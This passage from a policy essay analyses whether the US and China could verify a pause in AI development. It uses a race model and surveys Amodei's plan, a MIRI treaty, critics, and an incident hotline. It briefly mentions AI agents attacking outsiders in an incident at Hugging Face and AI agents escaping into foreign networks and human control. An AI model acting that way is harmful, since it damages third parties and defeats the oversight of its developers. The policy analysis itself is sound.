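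Uncertainty about the technology makes a pause more attractive. Doubling σ to 0.2 halves the threshold for equal states, from about 1.6 to 0.8. Roussel and colleagues did not include uncertainty about the rival's position, but they conjecture that it would also make a pause more attractive. They base this partly on earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and others, in which knowing too much about a rival's progress increased the danger. Inspections that revealed exactly who was ahead might therefore do harm, which is another reason to prefer checks that show only whether a party has complied.

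Doubt about whether the rival is really pausing works in the opposite direction. The model's payoffs can be used to calculate how confident a state must be in an equally strong rival before pausing becomes its better choice, with σ at 0.1:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Winner's advantage (W) | Confidence needed that the rival is pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no confidence is enough |
| 2 | 1 | 79% |
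| 2.5 | 1 | 61% |
| 2.5 | 0.7 | 31% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 1 | none needed |

The parties' beliefs about what is at stake therefore strongly affect how good verification has to be. Inspectors who could provide 65% confidence would be good enough at a cost of 2.5 but not at a cost of 2. At a cost of 1, perfect inspectors would make no difference, because the state would race even against a rival it knew had paused. The fourth row shows how much it would help if losing the race were less disastrous.

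Nobody can measure C, and the 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. The model also has only two players, who each choose once. A real agreement would let states watch each other and change course, which should make cooperation easier, but having more players would probably make it harder. The model can't predict what the parties will do, so it is useful mainly for identifying what they disagree about.

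### Keeping a lead

Amodei's answer to imperfect verification is to stay far enough ahead of China that cheating would not matter. He warns that democracies must not be naive about whether China would keep an agreement. According to 聯合新聞網's *狠踩大陸AI發展？*, he would therefore deny China powerful chips and the machines that make them, stop companies in authoritarian states from copying American models through distillation, and protect model weights from theft. HK01 reports that he thinks the United States could extend its lead over the next three to five years.

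A lead can replace some verification. Extending it from six to 18 months would triple all the times in the earlier table, so a project at three-quarters speed would need two years to overtake a paused America. Keeping chips from China would also slow a covert project. Fist and colleagues add that a longer lead would strengthen the American position in negotiations.

However, a lead protects only the country that has it. If the United States secretly broke a half-speed limit while China complied, it could double a six-month lead within a year. China has no such lead to protect it, so it would need much better verification than the United States would, inside American laboratories. The race model suggests that China would also have less reason to sign. Sinha calls Amodei's essay a Subversion document because Amodei assumes that the laggard will keep racing and wants to take away its chips.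 In the model, Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe. Sinha objects that the essay has three paragraphs on chips and only one sentence on sharing data about AI incidents with Beijing.

Past talks support the objection. When American officials met a Chinese delegation in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, the Chinese side dismissed their concerns as academic and raised export controls instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Export controls are a reasonable precaution for a government that expects no agreement, but if it wants one, it will probably have to negotiate over them.

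### Using restrictions as a threat

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China to bring about a mutual deal. The threat can work only if China can avoid the restrictions by agreeing to a deal and keeping its word, which permanent controls would not allow.

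The threat of a penalty can also make up for weak detection, so that verification that would be useless on its own is enough to sustain an agreement. In the race model at a cost of 1, a state that races against a paused rival gains about 0.07, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, a penalty of about 0.14 would remove the gain. With a 25% chance, the penalty would have to be about 0.29.

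A penalty has to do serious damage before the cheating succeeds. Trade restrictions take months or years to do that, and a state that had secretly built a decisively better AI system might no longer care about them. The United States would also have to be confident that China had cheated before imposing them, but evidence of a covert project is likely to be ambiguous, and a mistaken penalty could end the agreement. China can retaliate too, and in 2025 it restricted exports of rare earth metals, which American manufacturers depend on. The threat of trade restrictions seems best suited to violations that are visible and slow, such as building too many data centres, and it is weakest against a secret project that needs only a few months to succeed.

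### A strict treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is meant to leave a cheat with too few resources to build superintelligence. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely. The coalition would limit the scale of training, track chips, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The research ban is important because better methods could otherwise make a small hidden cluster sufficient. The treaty would therefore keep the speed of a covert project, as listed in the earlier table, close to zero.

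They acknowledge that under the agreement the world would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would lose money, and inspections could expose sensitive information. They also acknowledge some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think this risk is smaller than under current trends.

The treaty depends most on its ban on research, which is the hardest part to check. Inspectors can look for chips, but a forbidden idea may exist only in a few people's heads and a file of code. A state that broke the ban would be the only one making progress, and its rivals would have given up the lead that might have protected them. That risk is partly why Amodei rejects any halt.

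Scher and colleagues answer that racing is even more dangerous. Much of this disagreement is about C, the harm from losing control. Someone who puts C at 10 would pause without any assurance about the rival, and would see a treaty with imperfect inspections as a clear improvement. Someone who puts it at 2 would want nearly 80% confidence first, which a ban on research probably could not provide. Better sensors would reduce their disagreement but not end it.

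### Those who reject the project

President Trump has called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that whoever wins AI wins. The New Indian Express also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. In the race model, these beliefs correspond to almost no harm from losing control and the largest possible advantage for the winner, so racing is the right choice however good the inspectors are. Trump's position is consistent, and people who want an agreement would have to change his view of the danger before verification could affect his decision.

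*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when people would be most likely to lose control of it. If that is right, a government can't consistently set W at 1 and C at 0. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, so American leaders may be racing against a competitor with other aims. But China's public statements are weak evidence of what its government would do in secret.

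David Sacks objects, according to The New Indian Express, that OpenAI and Anthropic need nobody's permission to slow down, and that legal liability already gives them a reason to fix misaligned models. Liability has an advantage over a pacing agreement, because a court needs to establish only who caused the harm, not measure anyone's progress. Sinha replies that the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked outsiders, so customers had no reason to punish OpenAI by leaving, and that a court acts only after the damage. Liability would also do little about a catastrophe that nobody could pay for, or about a developer in another country.

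Many critics suspect the companies' motives. Vice President JD Vance compared their request for regulation to a Trojan horse, according to HK01's *AI科企巨頭齊呼籲發展減速*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which is winning the race. An agreement that froze the companies' current positions would suit the leader. This is a good argument for having governments write the rules, but a weaker one against the claim that the danger exists, since a company can profit from a warning that is true.

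The Chinese criticism is similar, but it is about America rather than Anthropic. Global Times' *Targeting China's AI* describes Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back first and negotiate afterwards, and calls this containment. It describes the sequence fairly, since the plan does keep chips from China whether or not China slows down. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that spreading "threat narratives" only disrupts global governance of AI. Global Times nevertheless accepts that AI could escape human control and calls this a challenge for all of humanity. Because the newspaper objects to the terms, its position leaves room for negotiation, unlike Trump's claim of a "hoax".

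Low trust remains an obstacle even for officials who accept the danger. According to HK01, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, said neither country seems to have an incentive to restrain its industry unless the other moves first.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China have so far agreed on measures that need little verification. In November 2024 they agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *US & China Just Agreed On Something* (Prompt Guy, 2026) reports that when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026, the two sides agreed to set up an AI dialogue, with a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Amodei welcomed the alert system in a footnote to his November essay.

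Such a hotline can work between countries that don't trust each other. A government whose AI agents had escaped into foreign networks would often want to explain quickly, before the other side mistook the intrusion for a deliberate attack. But it could also keep quiet about an incident to hide a secret model, and the hotline would give the other side no way to find out.

Nobody could easily check the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons. An inspector would have to stand in a command post during a crisis and judge whether an officer had considered the AI system's recommendation or merely approved it. The promise could still be worth keeping, because neither government wants its own weapons to start a war by mistake.

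None of these commitments limits training, capabilities or self-improvement, and Washington and Beijing disagree about whether the dialogue should lead to such limits. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants it to produce some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat talks about reducing risk as an arms control negotiation. Bill, in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, suggests quarterly meetings in a neutral country on dangers neither side can handle alone, including accidental nuclear escalation and engineered organisms. Those talks could at least settle what counts as an incident and how soon a government must report it. The two sides would have to write down those terms before either could accuse the other of breaking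 the agreement.
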